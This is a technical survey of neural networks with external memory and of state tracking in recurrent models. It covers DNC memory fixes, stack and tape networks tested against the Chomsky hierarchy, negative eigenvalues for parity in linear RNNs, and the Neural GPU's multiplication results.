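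The first term of *L* removes old links to and from a cell that the head is overwriting, and the second adds the new link. Entries from a cell to itself stay at 0. To move forward, a read head multiplies its previous weighting by the matrix:

next(i) = Σⱼ L(i, j)·r(j)

Swapping *i* and *j* in L moves a read head backward through the order in which locations were written. At each step, the controller sets how much to weight forward movement, backward movement and content matching for each read head.

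### Three items in three cells

Suppose the network stores A, B and C in an empty memory of three cells. All the cells are equally free, so the sort can list them in any order, say 2, 1, 3.

| Write | Usage of cells 1, 2, 3 beforehand | Allocation | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | None |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | L(1, 2) = 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | L(3, 1) = 1 |

To read the items back, a head first finds A by content, which puts its full weight on cell 2. The only non-zero entry in column 2 of the matrix is L(1, 2), so a forward step moves the head to cell 1, where it reads B. Column 1 then directs it to cell 3, where it reads C. A further step returns nothing, because no cell was written after C.

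If the controller frees cell 2 after reading A, the cell's usage drops to 0 and the controller can write a fourth item, D, there. That write erases L(1, 2), since w(2) is now 1, and sets L(2, 3) to 1. The order is now B, C, D, in cells 1, 3 and 2.

The matrix has N² entries for N cells, so the memory and computation it needs grow quickly with N. Graves and colleagues tried a sparse version that keeps only a few links per cell and found no discernible loss in performance.

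### Underground routes, family trees and block puzzles

The graph tasks present a graph as a series of triples in random order. Each triple names two nodes and the link between them, such as the stations Oxford Circus and Tottenham Court Road and the Central line. Graves and colleagues trained the networks on random graphs with random labels, using a curriculum in which each lesson had larger graphs, more links or longer paths. For most graph tasks, a network had to solve 90% of a lesson before moving to the next. The DNC needed such a curriculum in every experiment except one on question answering. The researchers then tested the networks, without retraining, on two specific graphs.

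| Task | Query | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | A starting station and the lines to take | Random seven-step routes on an Underground map with 84 links | 98.8% |
| Shortest path | Two stations | All four-step shortest paths on the same map | 55.3% |
| Inference | A person and a relation, such as maternal great-uncle | Four-step relations in a family tree with 54 links | 81.8% |

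On traversal, the best LSTM found in an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first lesson after almost two million training examples, while the DNC completed the whole curriculum after about one million. The DNC's shortest-path score is low, given that the program restricted its answers to links that existed on the map.

These graphs tested whether the network could move from random to realistic structure. Two of the three tests kept path lengths within the training range, which included shortest paths of up to five steps and relations of two to five steps. The family tree also used the same relation labels as training. In another experiment, Graves and colleagues trained a network on traversal with 256 memory cells, then varied the number of cells and the number of links in the graph. The network needed more cells as the number of links rose, and it seemed able to use whatever memory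 it had.

The network's internal activity on the Underground map looks like a sensible program. It wrote each triple to its own cell. While it answered, one read head followed forward links through the list of lines to take, and another used content matching to look up each station. A classifier trained on the network's write vectors could decode the lookup key as a station and a line with no destination, and the cell matching that key as the complete triple. This is a form of step agreement, but nobody altered the stored triples to check whether the route changed accordingly.

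The block puzzles used reinforcement learning, in which the network receives a reward for good results instead of a correct answer to copy. The network received up to ten goals, each a set of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and then had to carry out one of them by moving blocks between columns. Of the two architectures, each trained from 20 random seeds, only the DNC completed the curriculum. A classifier given the memory contents from just after the network had stored a goal could predict the network's first move 89% of the time, against 17% from move frequencies alone. The first move was apparently determined many steps before the network made it. But the board was always 3 × 3 with at most six blocks, so the results are weak evidence about larger problems.

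### Three faults in the memory

Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking*, traced some of the DNC's failures to three faults in how it finds memory cells.

The first is in the content match, which compares the key with the entire cell, including the data to be retrieved. Suppose the first two entries of a cell are a label and the last two are data, and the network searches for the label (1, 0) with the key (1, 0, 0, 0). The correct cell, (1, 0, 3, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32, because its data add to the vector's length. A cell with the wrong label and no data, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 0.71. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller output a mask *m* and multiply both the key and the cells by it before comparing them. If the mask hides the data, the correct cell scores 1 and the other still scores 0.71. In practice they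 kept every mask entry above 0.1, because values near 0 can block the derivatives that training needs. On associative recall, with 12 seeds per design, masking made many runs learn much faster.

The second fault is that freeing a cell lowers its usage but leaves its contents in place, so a content match can still find them. This matters when a network copies many sequences in turn and labels the start of each one. On the second sequence, the search for the label finds two equally good matches. The remedy is to multiply each cell's contents by ψ, the same factor that lowers its usage:

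M′(i) = ψ(i)·M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·v

where *e* is the erase vector and *v* the new content. Strictly, cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so shrinking a cell shouldn't hide it. It works because the program adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which pushes the score of a nearly empty cell towards 0.

Csordás and Schmidhuber tested this on up to 14 sequences of up to 8 vectors, with only 16 memory cells. The standard DNC failed, while a version with both this change and the next one reached zero error. They suspect that the original handles a small number of sequences by learning a different label for each, a method that would fail with more sequences. They could not confirm this because the labels are hard to identify in the network's numbers.

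The third fault is blur in the link matrix, which builds up as a head follows one link after another, as it does with the neural Turing machine's shifts. Csordás and Schmidhuber use the same remedy, sharpening the forward and backward weights by an amount the controller chooses. When copying, their network used the links for every sequence with sharpening, but without it hardly used the forward links and relied on content matching.

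They also measured combinations of the three changes on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short generated stories:

| Changes to the DNC | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| Erasing and sharpening | 15.3% |
| Masking, erasing and sharpening | 11.0% |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% |
| Masking and erasing | 9.5% |

Masking accounts for most of the gain. Sharpening made the results slightly worse, perhaps because these questions rarely depend on reading words back in order. The 3.8% error on bAbI highlighted in the 2016 paper was for the best of 20 networks, which averaged 16.7%. Neither the stories nor the copying experiment included test inputs longer than those in training.

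### Constraining the controller

Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, tested length directly. They suspected that long inputs push the LSTM controller into unexplored states. A program that loops over its input returns to the same few states, so they tried two ways of encouraging the controller to do so. State compression passes the LSTM's internal state through the function tanh at every step, which keeps each entry between −1 and 1. State regularisation adds a term to the training loss:

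1 − (average cosine similarity of the 5 most similar pairs of states)

This rewards the controller for returning close to a state it has already visited. Both versions use a modified LSTM that passes only this internal state from step to step, so the constraint applies to everything the controller itself carries forward.

Ofner and Kern trained ten networks of each kind per task on inputs of 5 to 15 symbols, with 50 memory cells, and tested them on up to 100 symbols. They then replaced the memory with one of 500 cells, without retraining, and tested the networks on up to 1,000 symbols. The table gives the longest input at which the median network scored above 95%. The score is per-symbol accuracy except in logic, which has a single answer, and in search, where it is based on the number of correct positions found.

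| Task | LSTM, 50 cells | Feed-forward, 50 cells | Both constraints, 50 cells | LSTM, 500 cells | Both constraints, 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort digits from 0 to 4 | 23 | 39 | 48 | 10 | 15 |
| Copy | 17 | 41 | 39 | 10 | 150 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 31 | 37 | 20 | 250 |
| Add bits in pairs, without carrying | 40 | 43 | 41 | 60 | 400 |
| Move the second half to the front | 16 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
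| Evaluate a logical formula | 32 | 0 | 29 | 25 | 20 |
| Find every position of a digit | 18 | 6 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The constraints roughly doubled the input length the network could handle in sorting and copying. With the constraints and the larger memory, it could copy inputs ten times as long as the longest training input and do pairwise addition on inputs about 27 times as long. The constraints didn't help with the last three tasks. In the successful tasks, the network mostly treats each symbol the same way, but to move half the sequence it must find a midpoint that depends on the length.

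Plots of the controller's states fit this explanation. In many successful networks, the states formed five clusters, one for each possible digit, and the controller kept returning to them as it read. The plain LSTM usually kept moving into new regions. But on the search task, some networks whose states looped in this way still failed on longer inputs, so looping alone is not enough. Ofner and Kern acknowledge that their networks may have become more robust without learning an algorithm.

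The results also bear on whether the controller bypasses the memory. A DNC computes its output as

y = W_y·h + W_r·r + b

where *h* comes from the controller and *r* is what the heads have just read. The first term allows an answer based on the controller's own state. Ofner and Kern cite Taguchi and Tsuruoka, who improved performance by removing it. A feed-forward controller limits the bypass in another way, because it has no state of its own and must keep everything in the memory system. This controller reached further than the LSTM on four tasks, but did poorly on the other three even at training lengths. With 500 cells, it never reached 95% on any task. Forcing a network to rely on its memory can therefore help it on longer inputs while making it dependent on the memory's size.

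### Larger memories and more planning steps

Graves and colleagues presented the DNC as a network whose memory could grow after training, because allocation doesn't depend on the number of cells. But content matching does depend on it, as in the neural Turing machine. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) trained DNCs with 200 memory cells to find shortest paths, then gave them 1,000 cells. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even on small graphs.

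To remedy this, they divided the key strength β by a number τ below 1. Suppose β is 8, one cell matches the key perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0. Without this change, the matching cell gets 94% of the weight in a memory of 200 cells but only 75% in a memory of 1,000. With τ = 0.65, the value they used when enlarging the memory fivefold, it gets over 99% in the larger memory. This restored accuracy on large graphs but reduced it somewhat on small ones, so they also tried enlarging the memory only as it filled up. Whenever the network had used 65% of its cells, they doubled the memory and multiplied τ by 0.85, which avoided the loss on small graphs.

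The DNC was also limited by time. In 2016, it had ten planning steps, which are steps without input, to work out a shortest path, whatever the size of the graph. Shamshoum and colleagues instead gave it *n* planning steps for a graph with *n* links. They trained on graphs of up to 75 links and tested on larger ones. The network with *n* steps generalised better than any network with a fixed number, and training it took no more computation than training the ten-step version. The next best network, which had the largest fixed number of steps, took four times as much computation to train. Extra steps also helped with finding the smallest convex polygon around a set of points. They made little difference to associative recall, where ten were already enough. No version generalised well on minimum cut, the task of finding the fewest links whose removal splits a graph.

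Shamshoum and colleagues then varied the number of steps at test time. The network trained with ten steps worked only when given about 5 to 15, so extra steps could not help it with larger graphs. The network trained with *n* steps was inaccurate until it had run for roughly *n* steps, then stayed accurate with more. It seems to finish its computation and hold the answer until the output is read, behaving more like an algorithm than a routine tied to a fixed step count.

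Some seeds did not produce this behaviour, and the networks trained from them also failed on larger inputs. The researchers continued training some of these failed networks with a random number of extra steps, which made the timing of the required answer unpredictable. This trained them to hold the answer and improved their results on larger inputs. Adding a fixed number of steps equal to the average had little effect.

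The standard DNC remains unreliable on some very simple tasks. *Modular Neural Computer* reports that a DNC learned to find the minimum of a short array but did not do so robustly on much longer ones. Much smaller networks with external memory have since generalized further. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a controller with 4,335 weights and unbounded memory learned to run Turing machines encoded in its input. It trained on five programs with inputs of at most 5 symbols, then succeeded on ten programs, five of them new, with inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested. The longest test run required over 15 million consecutive correct actions.

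## Recurrent networks with stacks and tapes on formal-language tasks

The neural Turing machine and the DNC can reach any memory cell at any step, and content matching becomes less precise as the number of cells grows. A network with a stack or a simple tape avoids this problem because its controller reads only the top item of the stack, or the cell under the tape head, however large the memory is. This restriction also makes it easier to predict which tasks the network can learn, because formal language theory relates tasks to the kind of memory they need.

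### Four levels of memory

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this ranking, now called the Chomsky hierarchy, in 1956 as a classification of grammars. Each level corresponds to a machine with a finite set of internal states and a particular kind of memory. Each machine can do everything the machines below it can.

| Level | Memory besides the internal states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | None | Parity of a bit string |
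| Context-free | A stack | Reverse a string: *abb* becomes *bba* |
| Context-sensitive | A tape whose length is limited by the input | Output a string twice: *abb* becomes *abbabb* |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Recognise the programs that eventually halt |

A stack suits reversal because it returns the last symbol first, but duplication needs the symbols in their original order. If a machine has put *abb* on its only stack, it must discard both *b*s to reach the *a*, although it will need them later. A tape head can move back to the *a* without erasing the *b*s.

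Some tasks can be solved with simpler memory than their level in the Chomsky hierarchy suggests. Sorting a string of digits from 0 to 4 is context-sensitive, but a machine can do it by counting how often each digit occurs. An LSTM can count without external memory because its internal state changes by addition.

### A stack that gradient descent can train

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave a simple recurrent network a stack that changes smoothly with the network's weights. At each step the controller produces a candidate value *z* and three weights that add up to 1: *p* for push, *q* for pop and *r* for no-op, which leaves the stack alone. The new top of the stack is

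s(0) = p·z + q·s_previous(1) + r·s_previous(0)

and each position *i* below it becomes

s(i) = p·s_previous(i−1) + q·s_previous(i+1) + r·s_previous(i)

The new stack is therefore a weighted average of three stacks, one for each action, much as the neural Turing machine's soft addressing averages over cells. Empty positions hold −1. Suppose the network has learned to reverse strings and gives its chosen action a weight of 1. On the string 1, 1, 0 it works as follows:

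| Step | Input | Action | Stack afterwards, top first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Push | 1 | |
| 2 | 1 | Push | 1, 1 | |
| 3 | 0 | Push | 0, 1, 1 | |
| 4 | Blank | Pop | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Blank | Pop | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Blank | Pop | Empty | 1 |

The controller reads the stack as the previous step left it, so at step 4 it can output the 0 and remove it at the same time.

If the weights at step 4 were instead 0.9 for pop and 0.1 for no-op, the new top would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That is close enough to 1, but the error builds up, and after 20 such pops the stack has moved up by only 18 places on average. Joulin and Mikolov therefore rounded the actions at test time, so that the network carried out one action completely at each step.

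The first tests of the Stack-RNN used counting patterns, such as *n* copies of *a* followed by *n* copies of *b*. The network read a continuous stream of such sequences and predicted each next symbol. Training used values of *n* below 20 and testing went up to 60. A simple recurrent network was right only at lengths it had seen. The Stack-RNN was right at every length on four of the five patterns. On the fifth (*n* *a*s, *m* *b*s, then *n* + *m* *c*s) it succeeded at 43% of lengths, which rose to 100% with rounding. Since rounding changes only how sharply the network acts, the errors apparently came from imprecise actions and not from a wrong rule.

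With several stacks, the network could use different stacks for different parts of a task. To follow *n* *a*s with 2*n* *b*s, it pushed onto two stacks while reading the *a*s. During the first half of the *b*s, it emptied the first stack and kept pushing onto the second. It then emptied the second stack during the second half. A special value near the bottom of the second stack marked the end of the sequence.

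Binary addition was less reliable. The two numbers had fewer than 20 digits between them in training and up to 60 in testing. Some runs generalised and others did not, even though Joulin and Mikolov restarted training from new random weights to find good solutions. In one network that succeeded, different stacks held the two numbers, and another stack switched between two values to record the carry.

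### Brackets that counting cannot check

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets. With one kind of bracket, a machine only has to count how many are open. Counting is not enough with two kinds, because in a string like ([)] both counts return to zero even though the nesting is wrong. A machine with a stack can push each opening bracket and check that each closing bracket matches the one on top of the stack.

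Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, presented the first neural networks to learn Dyck languages with more than one kind of bracket, handling up to six kinds. They used three architectures: a version of the Stack-RNN, an LSTM with a stack, and the "Baby-NTM", a simplified neural Turing machine that reads and writes only the first memory entry and rotates or shifts the contents to reach the others.

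They also explained why an earlier success with LSTMs was weak evidence. The LSTMs were given correctly nested strings with the final closing bracket missing, and they almost always supplied the right one. But a proxy that keeps a separate count for each kind of bracket would always be right, because only one count is above zero at the end. For ([], the count is one for round brackets and zero for square ones, so the answer is a round bracket. The test therefore can't distinguish this proxy from a stack, however long the strings are. The same problem affects a 2016 result by Deleu and Dureau, whose neural Turing machine appeared to imitate a stack and generalised to longer sequences, but with only one kind of bracket, for which a single count is enough.

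### Fifteen tasks and 20,910 models

Delétang and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts what networks learn in practice. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. In the main experiment, each model trained for a million steps on newly generated examples. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. Each score is the best per-symbol accuracy over ten seeds and several settings, and 90% counted as success.

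Their Stack-RNN combines the stack of Joulin and Mikolov with a controller of 256 units. Their Tape-RNN, inspired by the Baby-NTM, has five actions. The head can write and stay, write and move one cell left or right, or jump left or right by the length of the input without writing. These are nine of the rows that best separate the networks:

| Task | Level | Guessing | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
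|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Position on a five-step cycle | Regular | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | Context-free | 20 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 |
| Solve an equation modulo 5 | Context-free | 20 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
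| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Sort digits from 0 to 4 | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

The three kinds of recurrent network mostly match their levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Plain ones solve the regular tasks, a stack adds most of the context-free ones, and a tape adds several context-sensitive ones. But no network learned to solve equations. That task is context-free, but a machine has to evaluate the expression for all five possible values of the unknown at once. The LSTM learned to sort, which is consistent with its ability to count.

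Transformers don't fit the hierarchy. They failed at parity, the simplest kind of task, but succeeded at sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. Their parity scores stayed between 49.9% and 52.0% with 5 to 25 layers and up to ten million training steps. When a Transformer received its own earlier output symbols as input, its best score on duplication rose from 52.8% to 100%, but its score on sorting fell to 40.4%.

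The averages over seeds are much lower than the best scores. The Tape-RNN succeeded on 11 of the 15 tasks when judged by its best run on each, but on only 6 when judged by its average. It averaged 90.0% on duplication, 74.3% on binary addition and 60.9% on arithmetic with brackets. On parity, even the plain recurrent network averaged 95.5%, so at least one run failed.

The test strings averaged about 270 symbols, so if errors were independent, a model with a per-symbol score that rounds to 100.0 could still make a mistake in about one in eight reversed strings. The test inputs were also random, so the Tape-RNN's score on addition is weak evidence about sums with very long carries.

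Training lengths can determine whether a network learns the rule. Stack-RNNs trained to reverse strings failed on longer strings when the training range was below 10 symbols, but generalised when it was larger. Delétang and colleagues think that a network trained on a small range in effect memorises a lookup table.

### What the networks did inside

Delétang and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states to support the claim that some had learned the right algorithm. On parity, the states of the plain recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current parity and the last bit. Two clusters would be enough, but a machine with these four states also computes parity correctly. The Stack-RNN's states formed the same four clusters, and it never pushed anything onto its stack.

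On reversal, the Stack-RNN pushed until the first blank symbol arrived and popped from then on, as in the worked example above. On bracketed arithmetic, it pushed the current result when a bracket opened, left the stack unchanged while reading numbers and operators, and popped when the bracket closed. These observations show step agreement on a few inputs, but nobody changed a stored value to test whether the answer changed accordingly.

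One plot shows why a Transformer fails on long strings in the cycle task. On short strings, it can score well above chance by working out how many steps forward and back the input contains. But its attention weights add up to 1, so it computes frequencies rather than counts. One extra step changes a frequency by 5 percentage points in a string of 20 symbols, but by only 0.2 points in a string of 500. As the string grows, the internal states for different answers move closer together until the network can no longer separate them.

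The Tape-RNN's method was harder to interpret. When duplicating a four-symbol string, it wrote the string to the tape, used jumps to make a second copy, jumped back and read out the result. The jumps are built into the design and always cover a distance equal to the input length, so the network doesn't have to learn how to find the start of a long string. The DNCs that failed to move half a string in Ofner and Kern's tests had no such jumps. The Tape-RNN's score of 100% on duplication is therefore partly due to a step of the algorithm that its designers supplied.

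### Why one step per symbol rules out multiplication

All of these recurrent networks do a fixed amount of computation for each symbol they read or write. Between input and output, the Tape-RNN may also take up to twice as many extra steps as there are input symbols. For two 250-digit numbers, it can take at most about 2,000 steps: about 500 for reading, up to 1,000 extra steps and about 500 for writing. At each step it reads one cell on each of at most four tapes. Schoolbook multiplication of the same numbers needs 250 × 250 = 62,500 digit products.

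Computing several products in one step would work only up to some length, because the number of products grows with the square of the length. A larger memory doesn't change this. Delétang and colleagues conclude that multiplication is infeasible for the architectures they tested, all of which also failed to compute square roots, a task that involves multiplication. For these tasks, a network needs the number of operations to grow faster than the input length, as it does in the Neural GPU.

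### Parity in linear recurrent networks

Regular tasks need no external memory, and a plain recurrent network already solves them. But it is slow to train, because each state passes through a non-linear function before the next step can begin. Linear recurrent networks remove that function from the path between states:

h(t) = A(x)·h(t−1) + B(x)

Here the matrix A and the vector B depend on the current input *x*. As with the P-NTM's shifts, a computer can combine successive updates and so process a whole sequence in parallel. Several recent large language models include layers of this kind, such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers.

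The drawback was that these networks could not track parity. In Mamba, every entry of the state has its own multiplier between 0 and 1. Suppose the state has one entry and the input is all 1s. If each 1 multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 1, the state goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. The states after 30 and 31 ones differ by less than a billionth, although the correct outputs are opposite. A multiplier above 1 would make the state grow without limit. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the state would equal the number of ones, but the network would then have to tell odd from even for numbers of any size.

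A multiplier of −1 solves the problem. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 turns *h* into −*h* + 1. Starting from 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states 1, 1, 0, 1, which are the correct outputs. The state is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't drift as the string grows.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this limit in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Their version replaces the single multiplier with the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix scales certain directions. With finite precision, a linear recurrent network with any fixed number of layers can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. To address this, they widened the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which adds no computation.

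They tried this on Mamba and on DeltaNet, whose matrix is I − β·k·kᵀ for a vector *k* of length 1. With β = 1 the matrix erases whatever the state holds in the direction of *k*, and with β = 2 it reflects the state, as in a mirror. The original design limits β to 1. After training on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and testing on 40 to 256, the best of three runs scored as follows, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

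| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Arithmetic modulo 5 | The same with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| sLSTM, a non-linear recurrent network | | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

All the networks did badly on arithmetic with brackets, which is context-free and calls for a stack.

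Mamba's low score on arithmetic without brackets has a different cause. On a repeated input, a state with real multipliers eventually either settles or alternates between two values. Alternating is enough to count modulo 2, but counting modulo 3 needs a cycle of three values, which a rotation by 120° provides. Grazzi and colleagues proved that to count modulo any number that isn't a power of two, a network needs matrices whose products can rotate the state. DeltaNet can make the 120° rotation in two steps, by reflecting the state in two mirrors 60° apart.

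Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, added rotation to the Mamba design. Each input sets the angles by which pairs of state entries turn, so for parity a 1 can turn the state by 180° and a 0 can leave it unchanged. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) compares the design with altered versions. On counting modulo 3, Mamba-3 scored 95%, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, while versions with no rotation or a fixed one scored below 1%. The network therefore needs rotations that depend on the input. Mamba-3 also outperformed Mamba-2 at language modelling at 1.5 billion weights, so the change did not reduce its general ability.

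Plain recurrent networks remain hard to beat on these small tasks. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), networks trained on strings of 16 symbols scored 100% at length 64 on both parity and counting modulo 3, with all five seeds. The original Mamba, run once on each task, fell from nearly 100% accuracy at length 16 to 70% on one task and 57% on the other at length 64.

### Tracking permutations

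Many practical tasks depend on the order of the inputs, unlike parity and modular counting. The standard test is permutation tracking, in which each input rearranges a few items and the network must report the arrangement after every step. Earlier work had proved, under standard assumptions about precision, that Transformers and diagonal networks such as Mamba cannot track permutations of five items over sequences of arbitrary length. Following a chess game or the variables in a program is at least as hard.

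A reflection can swap two items. Any rearrangement of *k* items can be made with at most *k* − 1 swaps, and Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer with *k* − 1 reflections per symbol can track such rearrangements. DeltaNet has one reflection per symbol. In their tests, a single layer learned to track five items when every input either swapped two items or left them all in place. When the inputs could be any rearrangement, every network's exact-match accuracy had fallen to zero before length 30, which is shorter than the training length of 32. When each rearrangement was spread over four symbols, which allows four reflections, a five-layer DeltaNet could track about 50 rearrangements.

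Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, gave the network several reflections for each symbol. They trained single-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. To work reliably beyond 128, the network needed two reflections per symbol for three items and four for five items, as the theory predicts. For four items, the theorem suggests three reflections, but two were enough, because the 24 rotations of a cube rearrange its four long diagonals in all 24 possible ways, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections.

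Siems and colleagues then checked whether the network used this shortcut. In one of its 12 heads, both values of β were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, so both steps were reflections. Over 95% of the variation in that head's vectors *k* lay in three dimensions. This is stronger evidence of a mechanism than a plot of one example because it covers every possible input symbol. However, the researchers did not intervene on the network to test the mechanism.

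Training did not always find a solution that the network could represent. The same paper proves that a two-layer DeltaNet can track three items, but in its experiments the trained two-layer networks did poorly. Adding reflections also makes a layer slower. On sequences of 8,192 symbols, a layer with four reflections took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a layer with one.

Later designs have improved on these results without fully solving the five-item task at long lengths. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran the same test, training networks at length 128 and testing them at 512. Gated DeltaNet-2 beat the next best network by 21.8 points with three items but by only 1.3 points with five, where all the networks were still inaccurate. A network in *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses small blocks of freely interacting state entries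 instead of reflections. Both this network and an LSTM solved every permutation task in that paper.

Mamba-3's rotations are less suited to this task. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) classifies them as commuting, which means that the order in which they are applied does not affect the result. This is not a problem for counting, but a network that tracks permutations has to represent their order in some other way.

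Linear networks can also lose their advantage when the input doesn't fully specify each change. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned permutation tracking into short programs that rearrange variables and occasionally print their values. Linear networks capable of state tracking did well, while Transformers failed. But when some rearrangements were hidden and the network had to rely on the printed values, linear networks could do worse than non-linear ones.

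## The Neural GPU and its failures on long carries

Unlike the stack and tape networks, the Neural GPU performs enough operations for long multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, where a network trained on numbers of up to 20 bits multiplied 2,000-bit numbers with no observed errors. A year later, Price and colleagues found that such networks fail at addition when a carry has to pass through many digits, and these long carries almost never occur in random sums.

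### A convolution applied once per symbol

The Neural GPU is named after graphics processing units, chips that perform many simple operations at once. It writes the whole input into a grid of cells, then repeatedly updates all the cells at the same time, without a controller that moves through a memory. The grid has four columns and *n* rows, one for each input symbol, and each cell holds 24 numbers. The first column holds the input at the start and the answer after the last update.

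Each update uses convolutions, which compute a new value for a cell from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. If U ∗ s stands for the convolution of the grid's state *s* with weights U, one layer computes

u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)

r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)

c = tanh(U ∗ (r·s) + B)

s_new = u·s + (1 − u)·c

The products r·s, u·s and (1 − u)·c are computed entry by entry. The update gate *u* works like the gates of an LSTM. Where it is 1, the cell keeps its old content, and where it is 0, the candidate *c* replaces that content. The reset gate *r* controls how much of the old content goes into the candidate. One step consists of two such layers with different weights, and the network takes *n* steps on an input of length *n*.

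Two 20-bit numbers and the operator between them make 41 symbols, so the network applies 82 layers to 41 rows. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it applies 8,002 layers to 4,001 rows, using the same weights, about 30,000 of them. The numbers of rows and layers both increase with *n*, so the work grows as *n*², as multiplication requires.

The network also has to combine digits that start far apart. Information moves only a few rows per step, but it can cross the whole grid in *n* steps. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have finitely many states and all follow the same local rule. Atrubin's algorithm lets such an automaton multiply two *n*-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to *n*. The Neural GPU uses real numbers instead of discrete states, so there is good reason to think it can represent multiplication.

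### Results up to 2,000 bits

The two numbers come one after the other, lowest digit first, so 5 + 14 becomes 1010+0111 and the correct output is 11001. If the digits arrived in matching pairs, a machine that remembered one carry bit could add them. In this format, the network must first bring each pair together.

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with Joulin and Mikolov's stack network and with an LSTM that could look back at any input symbol through an attention mechanism. The scores are exact-match accuracy:

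| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 (training maximum) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 (training maximum) | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100% | Not tested | 0% |

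The LSTM had about 200,000 weights, far more than the Neural GPU, but could not fit the multiplication examples it trained on. The Neural GPU also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate sequences and to sort bits, again making no observed errors on much longer inputs.

### Training aids

These scores come from a search over 729 training runs, covering three values for each of six settings. Many runs produced networks that worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors at 2,000 bits. The stack network also had 729 training runs, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

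Training followed a curriculum. The network moved on to 7-bit numbers, for example, only once it got more than about 90% of 6-bit problems completely right. One batch in five, however, used a random length between 1 and 20 bits.

Relaxed weight sharing also helped training. When a network reuses one set of weights at every step, any change to them affects the whole computation, which makes training difficult. The researchers therefore started with six sets of weights and used them in rotation. A penalty that grew as the curriculum advanced pulled the six sets towards their average, which eventually replaced them all. Networks of the standard size had trouble fitting the multiplication examples without this method, but almost all of the 729 runs that used it fitted them.

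The third aid was a cutoff on the gates, which replaces the sigmoid with

max(0, min(1, 1.2·σ(x) − 0.1))

An ordinary sigmoid never reaches 1. If a gate that should preserve a value is 0.99 and nothing restores the loss, 44% of the value remains after the 82 layers of a 20-bit problem, but only 0.03% after the 802 layers of a 200-bit problem. The cutoff turns any gate above about 0.92 into exactly 1 and any gate below about 0.08 into exactly 0. Kaiser and Sutskever report that it helped slightly. Dropout, which set roughly a tenth of the grid's numbers to zero at each training step, mattered more, and no multiplication network reached 2,000 bits without it.

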